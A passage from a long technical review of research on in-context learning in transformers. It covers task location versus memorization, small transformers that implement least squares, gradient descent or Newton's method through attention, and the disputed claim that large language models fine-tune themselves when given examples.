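ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data and taking the size of the smallest file. The constants γ and α describe how fast evidence builds up. Early in training N is small, so the complexity term outweighs the loss term and the simpler general method appears first. Later the loss term outweighs the complexity term, and the memorizing predictor replaces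 the general one. With more tasks, the memorizing predictor is more complex and has a smaller advantage in loss, so this switch happens later. The delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

With three constants fitted to each problem, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs closely, with an R² of 0.97 in regression, where 1 would be perfect. The formula doesn't use the weights, so it describes what the networks do but not how they do it. It also conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' finding that above the threshold, more training only makes a transformer generalize better. In the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, though they allow that with enough tasks the two predictors might become so alike that the drift never finishes.

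Other researchers have seen the ability to learn from a prompt appear during training and then fade. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the model ended up with a hybrid strategy that used both its weights and the context. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorize more, which counts against the idea that size alone produces learners. Nobody has counted the tasks in internet text, so we can't use these thresholds to tell which side GPT-3 fell on.

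More variety in training doesn't always help, either. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) worked out the exact error of a simplified transformer on regression when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. If the first coefficient tended to be large in training and the last one small, a model that has seen many such tasks will expect this pattern and do worse on a new task that depends mostly on the last coefficient. Adding training tasks steadily reduced the error when training and test tasks matched, but could increase it when they matched badly. The paper's measure of mismatch also predicted the errors of more realistic transformers. Whether a rule is new is therefore a matter of degree, and a prompt can more easily teach a rule similar to those the training data made likely.

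### What later language models learn from a prompt

GPT-3's short context window limited most tests of learning to a few dozen examples. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) used prompts of up to a million tokens to hold records of experts playing chess and Atari games. Longer prompts matter to the dispute because task location predicts that extra examples soon become redundant. In the earlier calculation with two tasks, ten examples were enough to identify the task. Yet Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5 to 36 points higher with long prompts, some holding thousands of examples, than with a handful of examples on eleven kinds of task, including translation, finding the parity of 20-digit strings and classifying points in 64 dimensions. Recognizing parity doesn't take hundreds of examples, so at least part of the gain probably came from learning.

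Regression gives similar evidence. Vacareanu and colleagues (2024, abstract quoted in a comment on *Who models the models that model models*) gave several language models numerical examples. On one hard test problem, Claude 3 predicted better than many standard statistical methods fitted to the same kind of data, including random forests and gradient boosting.

De Wynter (2025) is much less impressed. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, he argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that experiments have to establish how well it works. He tested four language models on nine families of formal tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model, according to a summary by the training site DAIR.AI, also titled *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, according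 to Dickson (2025), in *LLM in-context learning (ICL) is learning, but not how you think*.

As the number of examples grew, accuracy rose steadily and the differences between models and between prompt styles shrank. But the models performed poorly when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy also varied widely between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and have only a limited ability to generalize to unseen tasks.

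Low scores on formal tasks are ambiguous because a model may have worked out the rule and then failed to carry it out, just as GPT-3 could recognize addition and still get five-digit sums wrong. The sensitivity to shifted test cases is harder to explain this way, since a model that had learned the rule should apply it to any input it can handle. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, similarly conclude that in-context learning is more than memorization of the training text but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

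Learning a language would be a more demanding test. A prompt of a million tokens can hold a whole grammar and dictionary, so length is no longer the obstacle it was for GPT-3. But in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, language models did worse than simple counting even on tiny random languages that need no dictionary. A model that translated well from a grammar book might be using its knowledge of related languages or copying from the book's sample sentences. Random languages rule out the first explanation, so the poor results on them are stronger evidence than a good translation would be.

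The failures reported in 2022 and 2023, and those of de Wynter's four models, all released by 2024, are now too old to provide more than a little evidence of what the models of late 2026 can't do. The successes are a safer guide to what current models can do. Since much weaker models could learn an arbitrary labelling or a simple numerical rule from a prompt, and improve at some harder rules when given hundreds of examples, current models should be able to as well. Flan-PaLM is a reason for some caution about this inference, because its extra training made it better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following labels that contradicted what it knew.

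## How small transformers carry out gradient descent in context

The transformers of Raventós and colleagues matched the answers of ridge regression, but that doesn't show how their layers computed those answers. Three papers from the second half of 2022 gave good evidence that a small transformer can run gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, the same type of procedure that set its weights. The networks in these papers were thousands of times smaller than GPT-3 and worked on lists of numbers, so whether language models do the same is a separate question.

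### Matching least squares

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues ran the full-sized test, with 20 secret coefficients, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (August 2022). Every prompt had its own coefficients w, and each example paired inputs x with the output y = w·x. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer with 9.5 million weights on 32 million such prompts to predict each output from the pairs before it. The best possible method for this problem is least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error and has the exact answer after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

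The transformer could not have done this by picking a stored set of coefficients. Even the best of the 32 million sets in its training data would have left an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well, although the best of those would have left an error of about 0.5.

Garg and colleagues then tested the transformer on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training. In one test, each of the 20 inputs kept the same sign in every example, while the query's signs were random. The error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004, which rules out a method that averages over nearby examples. Tripling the coefficients raised the error to 0.028. Tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, more than half the error of a network that ignores the prompt. A least-squares program would have made no error in any of these tests, so the transformer had learned a good approximation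 of least squares that works for inputs of roughly the size it trained on.

The same approach worked for other families of functions, with a new transformer trained for each. When only 3 of the 20 coefficients were nonzero, the transformer nearly matched Lasso, which is designed for such cases. When a small random neural network produced the outputs, the transformer given 100 examples did as well as a network of the same design trained on those examples with Adam. On random decision trees, the transformer's error was 0.12, against 0.62 for the popular program XGBoost. This comparison somewhat favors the transformer, because it had been trained beforehand on exactly this kind of tree and XGBoost had not.

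Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with known methods. The methods are easiest to tell apart on prompts with fewer examples than coefficients, because many sets of coefficients then fit perfectly and each method selects among them differently. If the only example has inputs 1 and 2 and output 5, the coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit. Standard least-squares software returns (1, 2), because its squares have the smallest sum. On problems with eight coefficients and no noise, a 16-layer transformer also matched the smallest-sum solution when many solutions fit, and its predictions stayed very close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours and a single pass of gradient descent matched the transformer's predictions much less closely.

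When the researchers added noise to the outputs, ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, became the best match for the transformer. The shrinkage that fitted best was the amount a Bayesian would use for that level of noise, as Ortega and colleagues' theory predicts for a well-trained network.

A one-layer transformer was closest to a single step of gradient descent, although even that match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers were closest to least squares. The data were the same for all of them, so the method a network learns depends partly on how much computation it can do.

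Akyürek and colleagues also trained small probe networks to read two quantities from the transformer's activations on a problem with four coefficients. One was the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, in which each example's inputs are multiplied by its output, and the other was the least-squares coefficients. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12, the order in which a program would compute them. A flexible probe can compute a quantity that the network never did, a problem that also affected the translators of Mikulik and colleagues. To check for this, Akyürek's team trained a transformer on problems where every coefficient was always 1, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes recovered the sum much less well from that network. This is fair evidence that the first transformer computes both quantities, but so does nearly every method for solving the problem, including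 gradient descent and ridge regression.

The same paper proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out a step of gradient descent on one example, and it lists the operations in order. But the proof only shows that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

A much simpler construction came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which first appeared in December 2022. It needs only one attention layer with the softmax removed, known as linear attention. To see why it works, start with the squared loss on the examples in the prompt:

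L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its gradient is Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If the coefficients start at zero, the gradient is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and one step of size η moves them to w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input, the query, is then:

w₁·x_query = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

A linear attention layer returns v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …, the same sum that came up earlier with Gwern's fast weights. If the layer's weights are set so that each key is an example's input, each value is that example's output multiplied by η, and q is the query's input, this sum is identical to the one from gradient descent. The step size η is fixed in the network's weights, while w₁ exists only implicitly, in what the layer computes from the prompt.

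A prompt might contain two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent from a weight of zero gives w₁ = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1 and predicts 3.0. The attention layer gives 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3), which is also 3.0.

A second step needs the errors left by the first. In the construction, the layer therefore updates every token, including those of the examples, replacing each example's output with the part that the first step failed to predict. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) become (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the next layer uses these errors as its targets. It adds 0.1 × (1×1×3 + 2×2×3) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5.

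| | Target left for input 1 | Target left for input 2 | Prediction for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| After three layers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 |

The transformer changes the examples and never stores the coefficients w, but its predictions are the same as those of an ordinary program that keeps the examples fixed and updates w.

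Each layer halves the remaining error because the step size times the sum of the squared inputs is 0.1 × 5, or one half. A step size of 0.2 would have reached 6 in one layer, and anything above 0.4 would make the predictions swing further from 6 with every layer. A fixed step size that works for these examples can also fail on others that follow the same rule. If the examples were (3, 6) and (6, 12), one layer with step size 0.1 would predict 27 for the query 3 instead of 6.

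### What training finds

To test whether training arrives at these weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best on average over 10,000 problems. The layer and the gradient step had the same loss on new problems and made nearly the same predictions. They also measured how much each prediction changed when they nudged each of the query's inputs. For a linear rule, these sensitivities are its coefficients, and those of the layer and the gradient step agreed almost perfectly.

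Two different programs could still produce the same results on all of these tests, so the researchers also examined the weights. After a simple rescaling that doesn't affect the layer's output, the trained weights looked like the construction. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss as either, whereas averaging two networks that work differently normally gives one that performs badly. The match also held outside the training conditions. On larger inputs, both methods failed at the same rate, as expected if both use a step size tuned for smaller ones. When the researchers applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, with its updates reduced by a quarter, its loss kept falling just as gradient descent's did.

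The layer needed varied training to learn the gradient step. With only 128 training problems, it did not learn the step, but with more than 2,048 it matched the step almost perfectly.

This is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, because it identifies the mechanism in the weights. But calling that mechanism "gradient descent" is partly a choice. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a single step from zero is also a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that adds up the examples' outputs, weighted by how similar each example is to the query. A reader who saw only the one-layer network could just as correctly call it a similarity lookup. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether later layers work on the errors that earlier ones left.

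### Deeper networks improve on plain gradient descent

Networks with several linear attention layers did work on those errors, but they had lower losses than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that they could account for the difference with one more operation, which also changes the inputs in every token:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

X is the matrix of all the example inputs, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number set by training. They called this extended version of gradient descent GD++.

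The extra operation helps when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. Suppose the squared inputs add up to 10 in one direction and 1 in the other. The larger sum limits the step size. With η = 0.1, one step removes all of the error in the first direction but only a tenth of it in the second. The operation changes each sum λ to λ(1 − γλ)², so with γ = 0.05, the 10 becomes 2.5 and the 1 becomes about 0.9. A step size of 0.4 is now safe, and one step removes 36 percent of the error in the second direction.

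A network that applied the same layer twice matched GD++ almost exactly, in both its predictions and its weights. A network with five different layers also matched GD++ once each layer had its own η and γ. But the simple correction that had let the researchers average the weights no longer worked for this network, so the evidence for deeper networks comes more from their behaviour than from their weights.

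Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, think that gradient descent is the wrong comparison for deeper transformers. They compared the predictions that could be read from successive layers with the steps of a method known as Iterative Newton. This method uses second-order information, meaning how the gradient itself changes as the coefficients change. For least squares, that comes down to inverting the matrix S = XᵀX, where X now has one row per example, and the method improves a guess M at the inverse by repeating:

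M ← 2M − MSM

In the doubling example, S is 5, so its inverse is 0.2. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is 10, so the prediction for the query 3 is M × 10 × 3. Both methods start from M = 0.1, so their first prediction is 3.0.

| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 1 | 4.500 | 4.500 |
| 2 | 5.250 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 4 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining fraction of the error, while each step of Newton's method squares it. Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer of their transformers made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and that gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match this. Their transformers also worked well on inputs that varied far more in some directions than in others, where gradient descent does poorly. They proved that a transformer can run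 k iterations of Newton's method with only a few more than k layers. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that linear attention alone can carry out one such iteration in two layers, and extended second-order methods to logistic regression.

The two accounts are similar, since both describe a procedure that refines an estimate layer by layer to reduce a squared error. The extra operation in GD++ resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse of XXᵀ, as von Oswald and colleagues noted, so it too performs part of a matrix inversion. Trained transformers with more than one layer usually learn something faster than textbook gradient descent.

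### What is optimal for one layer

Experiments can't rule out that some other setting of the weights would have done better. But in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved that when the inputs are independent and normally distributed, any single linear attention layer with the lowest possible training loss carries out exactly one step of gradient descent from zero.

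Mahankali and colleagues' proof also explains why the trained layer takes a gradient step. Apart from a constant, the training loss is the squared distance between the coefficients that the layer implicitly uses and those of ridge regression, so training pushes the layer towards ridge regression. But ridge regression requires inverting a matrix, and a single linear layer can only multiply and add. One gradient step is the closest it can come, so the result depends as much on the limits of the architecture as on the problem. The same result holds when the outputs come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network. The layer still fits a linear rule, because it can't represent any other kind.

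Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, had proved a similar theorem a month earlier and covered inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The best layer then uses a separate step size for each direction, which is called preconditioning. With n examples and a variance of λᵢ in direction i, the best step size is:

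ηᵢ = 1 / [(n + 1)λᵢ + Σₖ λₖ]

With many examples, the first term dominates, and the step in each direction is inversely proportional to the variance in that direction. With few examples, the second term makes all the steps smaller and more alike, which is a sensible precaution with so little data. The layer learns these variances during training, so they are already in its weights when it reads a prompt.

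The formula also gives the error left after a single layer. With n examples and d inputs, each with a variance of 1, the best step size is 1/(n + d + 1), which leaves (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the original error. For 20 inputs and 40 examples, that fraction is 0.34. Garg and colleagues measured 0.0006 in their 12-layer transformer, so one gradient step was only a small part of what that network did.

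Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training a one-layer network reaches the optimum if the training steps are infinitely small. The theory is weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that several preconditioned steps, and also GD++, correspond to critical points of the training loss, where the loss is flat. A critical point need not be the lowest point, and they also showed that the loss can have several critical points. In their experiments, three-layer networks settled near the predicted points, with a loss close to zero.

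### From worked examples to sequences

All these networks trained on lists of input-output pairs, so their training directly rewarded learning from examples. GPT-3's didn't. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case each item was a list of numbers s, and the next item was always the current one multiplied by a hidden matrix, with a new matrix for each sequence. A model that predicts well has to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far, for example by reducing this loss:

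L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(next) − Φ s(current)‖²

The sum runs over all neighbouring pairs seen so far, and Φ is the estimate. The researchers hypothesized that training the model on prediction would install a procedure that reduces this loss, even though nobody gave the model the loss itself. They called that procedure a mesa-optimizer, though it fits the 2019 definition only if "search" is read broadly.

The gradient step needs an input and its output in the same token, but an ordinary sequence has one item per token. In the trained transformers, the first layer fixed this by copying each item into the next token. The evidence is that a linear probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from that layer's output at any position. In the earlier regression work, von Oswald and colleagues had seen signs of the same copying in a two-layer network.

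When the researchers supplied tokens that already held neighbouring items, a single linear attention layer learned the gradient step almost exactly, as before. Six-layer networks were harder to interpret. The researchers could replace each attention head's 3,200 weights with a formula containing 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy, but they could not match the formula exactly to a known algorithm. Probes, which gave less precise evidence, showed that the next item became easier to decode with every layer, as did a version of the current item rescaled in the way that speeds up gradient descent.

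The researchers then tested full transformers with three and seven layers, including softmax. As the sequence grew longer, the error fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the theoretical procedure. This agreement is more impressive because they had tuned the procedure to predict well, not to imitate the transformer. However, the evidence is still a match between error curves, supported by probes, and it tells us less about the weights than the one-layer results do.

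These models could also do few-shot learning without having been trained for it. Given a list of inputs and outputs from a regression problem, they predicted new outputs better as the list grew. They were not very efficient at it, which von Oswald and colleagues traced to the copying layer. This layer joins every item to the next, so when a list alternates inputs and outputs, it also pairs each output with the following input. This adds n − 1 false examples to the n real ones, which can make the error rise before it falls.

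### When one step is not enough

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, worked out conditions under which training on sequences leads to the gradient step. They analysed one linear attention layer trained on sequences in which each coordinate keeps its size and changes only in phase from item to item. If the coordinates of the first item are independent and average zero, and the weights start out with a certain simple structure, training converges to a layer that performs one step of gradient descent in context.

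Yet the resulting model may predict badly. When the first item comes from a normal distribution, the prediction for each coordinate is on average only a fifth of the true value, however long the sequence. This happens because the model has a single step size, while a coordinate that starts out twice as large as another needs a step a quarter of the size, and sizes vary a lot under a normal distribution. Training leads to a step of 1/(5σ²), where σ² is the variance, because large coordinates contribute most to the loss and a larger step would increase their errors. If every first item has just one nonzero coordinate, always of the same size, one step size works for all sequences and the model predicts perfectly.

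Zheng and colleagues also proved that when the first item is always a list of ones, training does not teach the layer plain gradient descent. In their simulations, the layer learned something like preconditioned gradient descent instead. Both results concern a single layer and are consistent with the regression work, where one gradient step was the best a layer could do and was often not very good.

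One remedy is to build a better layer. The 2023 paper on sequences introduced the mesa-layer, which replaces the single gradient step with the complete solution of a ridge regression on the keys and values:

Φ = (Σ vkᵀ)(Σ kkᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

The first bracket is what linear attention computes. The second corrects for how much the keys vary and overlap, and λ controls the shrinkage. In the doubling example, with λ = 10, the layer gives Φ = 10/5.1, or about 1.96, and predicts 5.88 for the query 3, compared with 3.0 from the gradient step. A network with one softmax layer to copy items and one mesa-layer to fit them beat ordinary seven-layer transformers on the tasks in the paper. Von Oswald and colleagues took this result as further support for their hypothesis, because deeper standard transformers came closer to the same performance. However, their layer was slow to train on hardware designed to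 process many positions at once, because it updated the inverse one item at a time.

MesaNet, a language-model architecture that von Oswald and others published in 2025, removed much of that drawback. It processes the sequence in chunks and solves the regression with the conjugate gradient method, a fast iterative solver. At around a billion weights, it predicted text better than earlier recurrent models, especially where long contexts mattered, but it needed more computation for each prediction. MesaNet contains an optimizer that runs as the model processes text, but its designers built it in. It therefore shows that such a procedure is useful for language, not that ordinary training would produce one.

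### What softmax changes

Most language models use the softmax that the simplest constructions leave out, so each attention layer returns a weighted average of the values. In the doubling example, with the outputs as values, softmax turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer predicts 3.9. Whatever the query, the prediction can't exceed 4, the largest output in the prompt. Scaling up the values would raise this limit but not remove it.

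In the 2022 regression tests by von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax attention head did worse than a gradient step, but two heads did much better. When an attention score a is small, its exponential is roughly 1 + a. The gradient step uses the a term, while the 1 adds an unwanted average of all the outputs. A second head can subtract that average, and the trained weights showed the two heads cancelling each other this way. The match with gradient descent was still weaker than for linear attention, and layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, also weakened it.

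The later work on sequences suggests that softmax matters less in deeper layers. The researchers trained a linear layer to imitate one softmax layer of a trained transformer, then replaced the softmax layer with it. When the items had enough dimensions, the replacement made very little difference except in the first layer, where softmax does the copying.

Softmax attention can also carry out a different kind of gradient descent, which adjusts a whole function instead of a list of coefficients. Such a method relies on a kernel K, a measure of how similar two inputs are, and for squared loss one step from zero predicts:

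η Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x_query)

If K is the product xᵢ·x_query, this is the linear case again. If K is the exponential of that product, this is softmax attention without the division by the sum of all the exponentials. That division acts as a step size that depends on the prompt. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh extended this idea to classification tasks in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (October 2025). They found that transformers can still learn gradient descent there, in the space of functions the kernel defines, and that softmax gives it a learning rate that adapts to the context. Linear attention has to use the same step size for every prompt, so softmax may help the inner learner on these tasks.

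## Do real language models learn in context by gradient descent?

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (December 2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues extended the gradient-descent account from small regression networks to full language models. They argued that a GPT model reading worked examples is in effect fine-tuning itself, with the updates held in its activations instead of its weights. This is a much bolder claim than von Oswald and colleagues made the same month in their work on linear attention, where the networks adjusted the coefficients of a simple rule.

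### Attention rewritten as fine-tuning

The argument uses the algebra of fast weights, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber developed in the early 1990s and that Gwern later applied to GPT-3. Leave out the softmax, and separate the tokens of the examples from the tokens of the question that follows them. The output of an attention head for a query q is then:

output = W₀q + (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q = (W₀ + ΔW) q

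W₀ collects the contributions of the question's own tokens, and the sum in brackets runs over the examples' tokens. Without examples, the output would be W₀q, so the examples have the same effect as adding ΔW to the weight matrix W₀.

Gradient descent changes an ordinary linear layer by a sum of the same shape:

ΔW = e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + …

Here xᵢ is the layer's input for training example i, and eᵢ is an error signal that indicates how the layer's output should have changed to lower the loss. Because the two sums match term by term, Dai and colleagues called the attention values "meta-gradients". In their account, the model produces meta-gradients as it processes the examples and applies them to itself through attention.

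Critics in the alignment community objected that this result comes largely from the choice of names. An error signal depends on how far an output was from its target, but an attention value is a token's activations multiplied by a fixed matrix, and nothing in the algebra makes it an error. In the earlier doubling example, a layer whose values are 0.1 times each output moves the prediction from 0 to 3.0, when the right answer is 6. If the sign of the values is reversed, the layer predicts −3.0, and its error grows from 6 to 9. The rewriting fits this second layer equally well, so its values would also count as meta-gradients, even though using the examples makes its prediction worse. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided this problem by working out which weights make the values act as errors, then checking that training produced those weights.

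### The comparison on six datasets

Dai and colleagues also ran experiments on two GPT-type models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They gave the models prompts with up to 32 examples from each of six classification datasets, then fine-tuned the same models on the same examples. To keep the comparison close, they took one gradient step per example, in the order of the prompt, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. They tried dozens of learning rates and kept the best.

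The table shows accuracy for the smaller model. The last column shows the percentage of cases the model got right with examples in the prompt, among those it got wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | No examples | Fine-tuned | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning's gains also made in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two labels (SST2) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
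| Sentiment, five labels (SST5) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| Inference (CB) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

Dai and colleagues stressed the last column, which averages about 86 percent. But a method that answers nearly every case correctly will also answer most of the cases that another method fixes. On SST2, prompting with examples gave the right answer in 92.7 percent of all cases and in 91.8 percent of the cases that fine-tuning fixed. The overlap is more impressive on SST5 and CB, though CB has only 56 test cases.

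The accuracies fit the theory poorly. On SST2, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.4 points, while putting the same examples in the prompt raised it by 22.2. If reading the examples amounted to this kind of fine-tuning, the two gains should be similar. In-context learning could still be a better kind of fine-tuning, but then the experiment compared it with the wrong kind.

The other evidence came from inside the models. At each layer, the researchers recorded how the attention output changed when they added examples, and how it changed when they fine-tuned instead. They compared the two changes using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine averaged 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. The two methods also produced similar rankings of the example tokens by how much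 attention they received, with a correlation of about 0.2, compared with zero for random weights.

A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, close to a right angle. Random noise is also too easy a baseline to beat. Both methods push the model towards answering "positive" or "negative" instead of other words, so their effects should overlap somewhat however each works.

Dai and colleagues then used the analogy to design a new attention layer. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, so they added a running average of earlier values to the attention output. In models with 350 million weights, this raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. But the change also makes the model favour recent tokens, which they noted other researchers had found helpful in language modelling, so gradient descent isn't needed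 to explain the gain.

### Untrained networks score about as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated these measurements on the smaller model and found a fault in the main one. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to length 1 before calculating the changes. Suppose the output without examples is (1, 0, 0), and two unrelated changes turn it into (1, 1.73, 0) and (1, 0, 1.73). The changes are at right angles, so their similarity should be zero. Rescaling turns the outputs into (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87), so both changes now include −0.5 in the first position. This raises their similarity to 0.25, higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

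They also corrected the comparison of attention maps, which record how strongly the model attends to each token of the question. The original test compared the maps themselves, which are partly alike because both methods start from the same model. The corrected test compares only the changes each method makes to the maps.

The most damaging test by Deutch and colleagues used a network with random weights. An untrained network can't learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows must come from the architecture or the measurement. The table gives averages of the scores they reported on five of the six datasets.

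| Network | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and layer norms trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference on attention outputs. The trained network scored higher on attention maps, so the paper's statement that untrained models score higher holds only for the first measure. However, about three-quarters of the trained network's lead on attention maps comes from one dataset, SST5.

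Deutch and colleagues also gave a structural reason why reading a prompt can't be ordinary fine-tuning. In a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so what happens at layer 5 can't depend on layer 20. Fine-tuning measures the error at the output and passes it backwards, so the update to layer 5 depends on every layer above it. They tried a version of gradient descent without this backward flow, in which each layer guesses the next token and adjusts only its own weights. It resembled in-context learning more closely, with average similarity rising from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention maps. These scores are still low, and the researchers suspected that the larger updates had contributed.

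This is good evidence against the claim that a language model fine-tunes itself layer by layer, but much weaker evidence against the idea that some layers run gradient descent on a small model of the examples, as von Oswald's networks did. That small model is a simple function represented in the activations, and computing its gradient requires no information from later layers. Deutch and colleagues make this distinction and complain that researchers use "gradient descent" for both.

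### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA, an openly available language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Their main argument is that language models often answer differently when the same examples are reordered, whereas standard gradient descent gives the same result in any order because it averages the gradient over all examples before each step. When they gave LLaMA eight news articles with topic labels in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied much more than those of models fine-tuned on the same articles. GPT-J and Qwen-7B behaved similarly.

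Deutch and colleagues replied that gradient descent also depends on order if it processes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' work. For example, take a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at zero. Training it with a step size of 0.1 on the input-output pair (1, 2) and then on (2, 6) gives a prediction of 3.96 for the input 3, while the reverse order gives 3.84.

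Shen and colleagues did test gradient descent with small batches, and LLaMA was still more sensitive to the order of examples in its prompt. But they fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples and measured every 20 passes, and fine-tuning's sensitivity to order shrank with training. Dai and colleagues had used a single pass, so the result is strong evidence against equivalence with long fine-tuning but much weaker evidence against their version.

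For each test case, Shen and colleagues also listed the ten most probable next tokens after fine-tuning and with examples in the prompt, and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was smaller than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also had little overlap, so the result rules out only the particular settings they tried, not gradient descent in general.

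The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss. LLaMA fine-tuned on eight examples scored 49 percent on SST2 and 42 percent on news topics. With 512 examples it scored 75 and 69 percent, which the researchers call comparable to its accuracy with a few examples in the prompt. They suggest that, given a prompt, the model recognizes the task and draws on what it already knows, while fine-tuning on only a few examples mostly overfits. In-context learning also did better when they fine-tuned only one layer's value matrix, where von Oswald's construction places the implicit model. They could not test every part of the network, and they conclude that equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

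Another of their arguments, based on sparsity, is less convincing. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99 percent of the numbers in the key and query matrices of von Oswald's construction would be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. But the construction has so many zeros because it keeps inputs and outputs in separate, neatly aligned positions. A model that stored the same information in rotated form could do the same calculation with hardly any zeros in those matrices. Von Oswald and colleagues had noted that their weights are not unique and that only certain products of the matrices have to match.

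### How far the regression results reach

Shen and colleagues distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent from the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The regression papers established the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, because their networks trained only on lists of examples. Von Oswald's later networks trained on sequences made by multiplying by a hidden matrix, which are still much closer to regression than to text.

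In the body of their paper, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that their findings are "restricted to small Transformers and simple regression problems" and expected them to explain only part of what larger models do. They also hypothesized that gradient descent explains in-context learning more broadly, and the paper's title, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, omits these limits.

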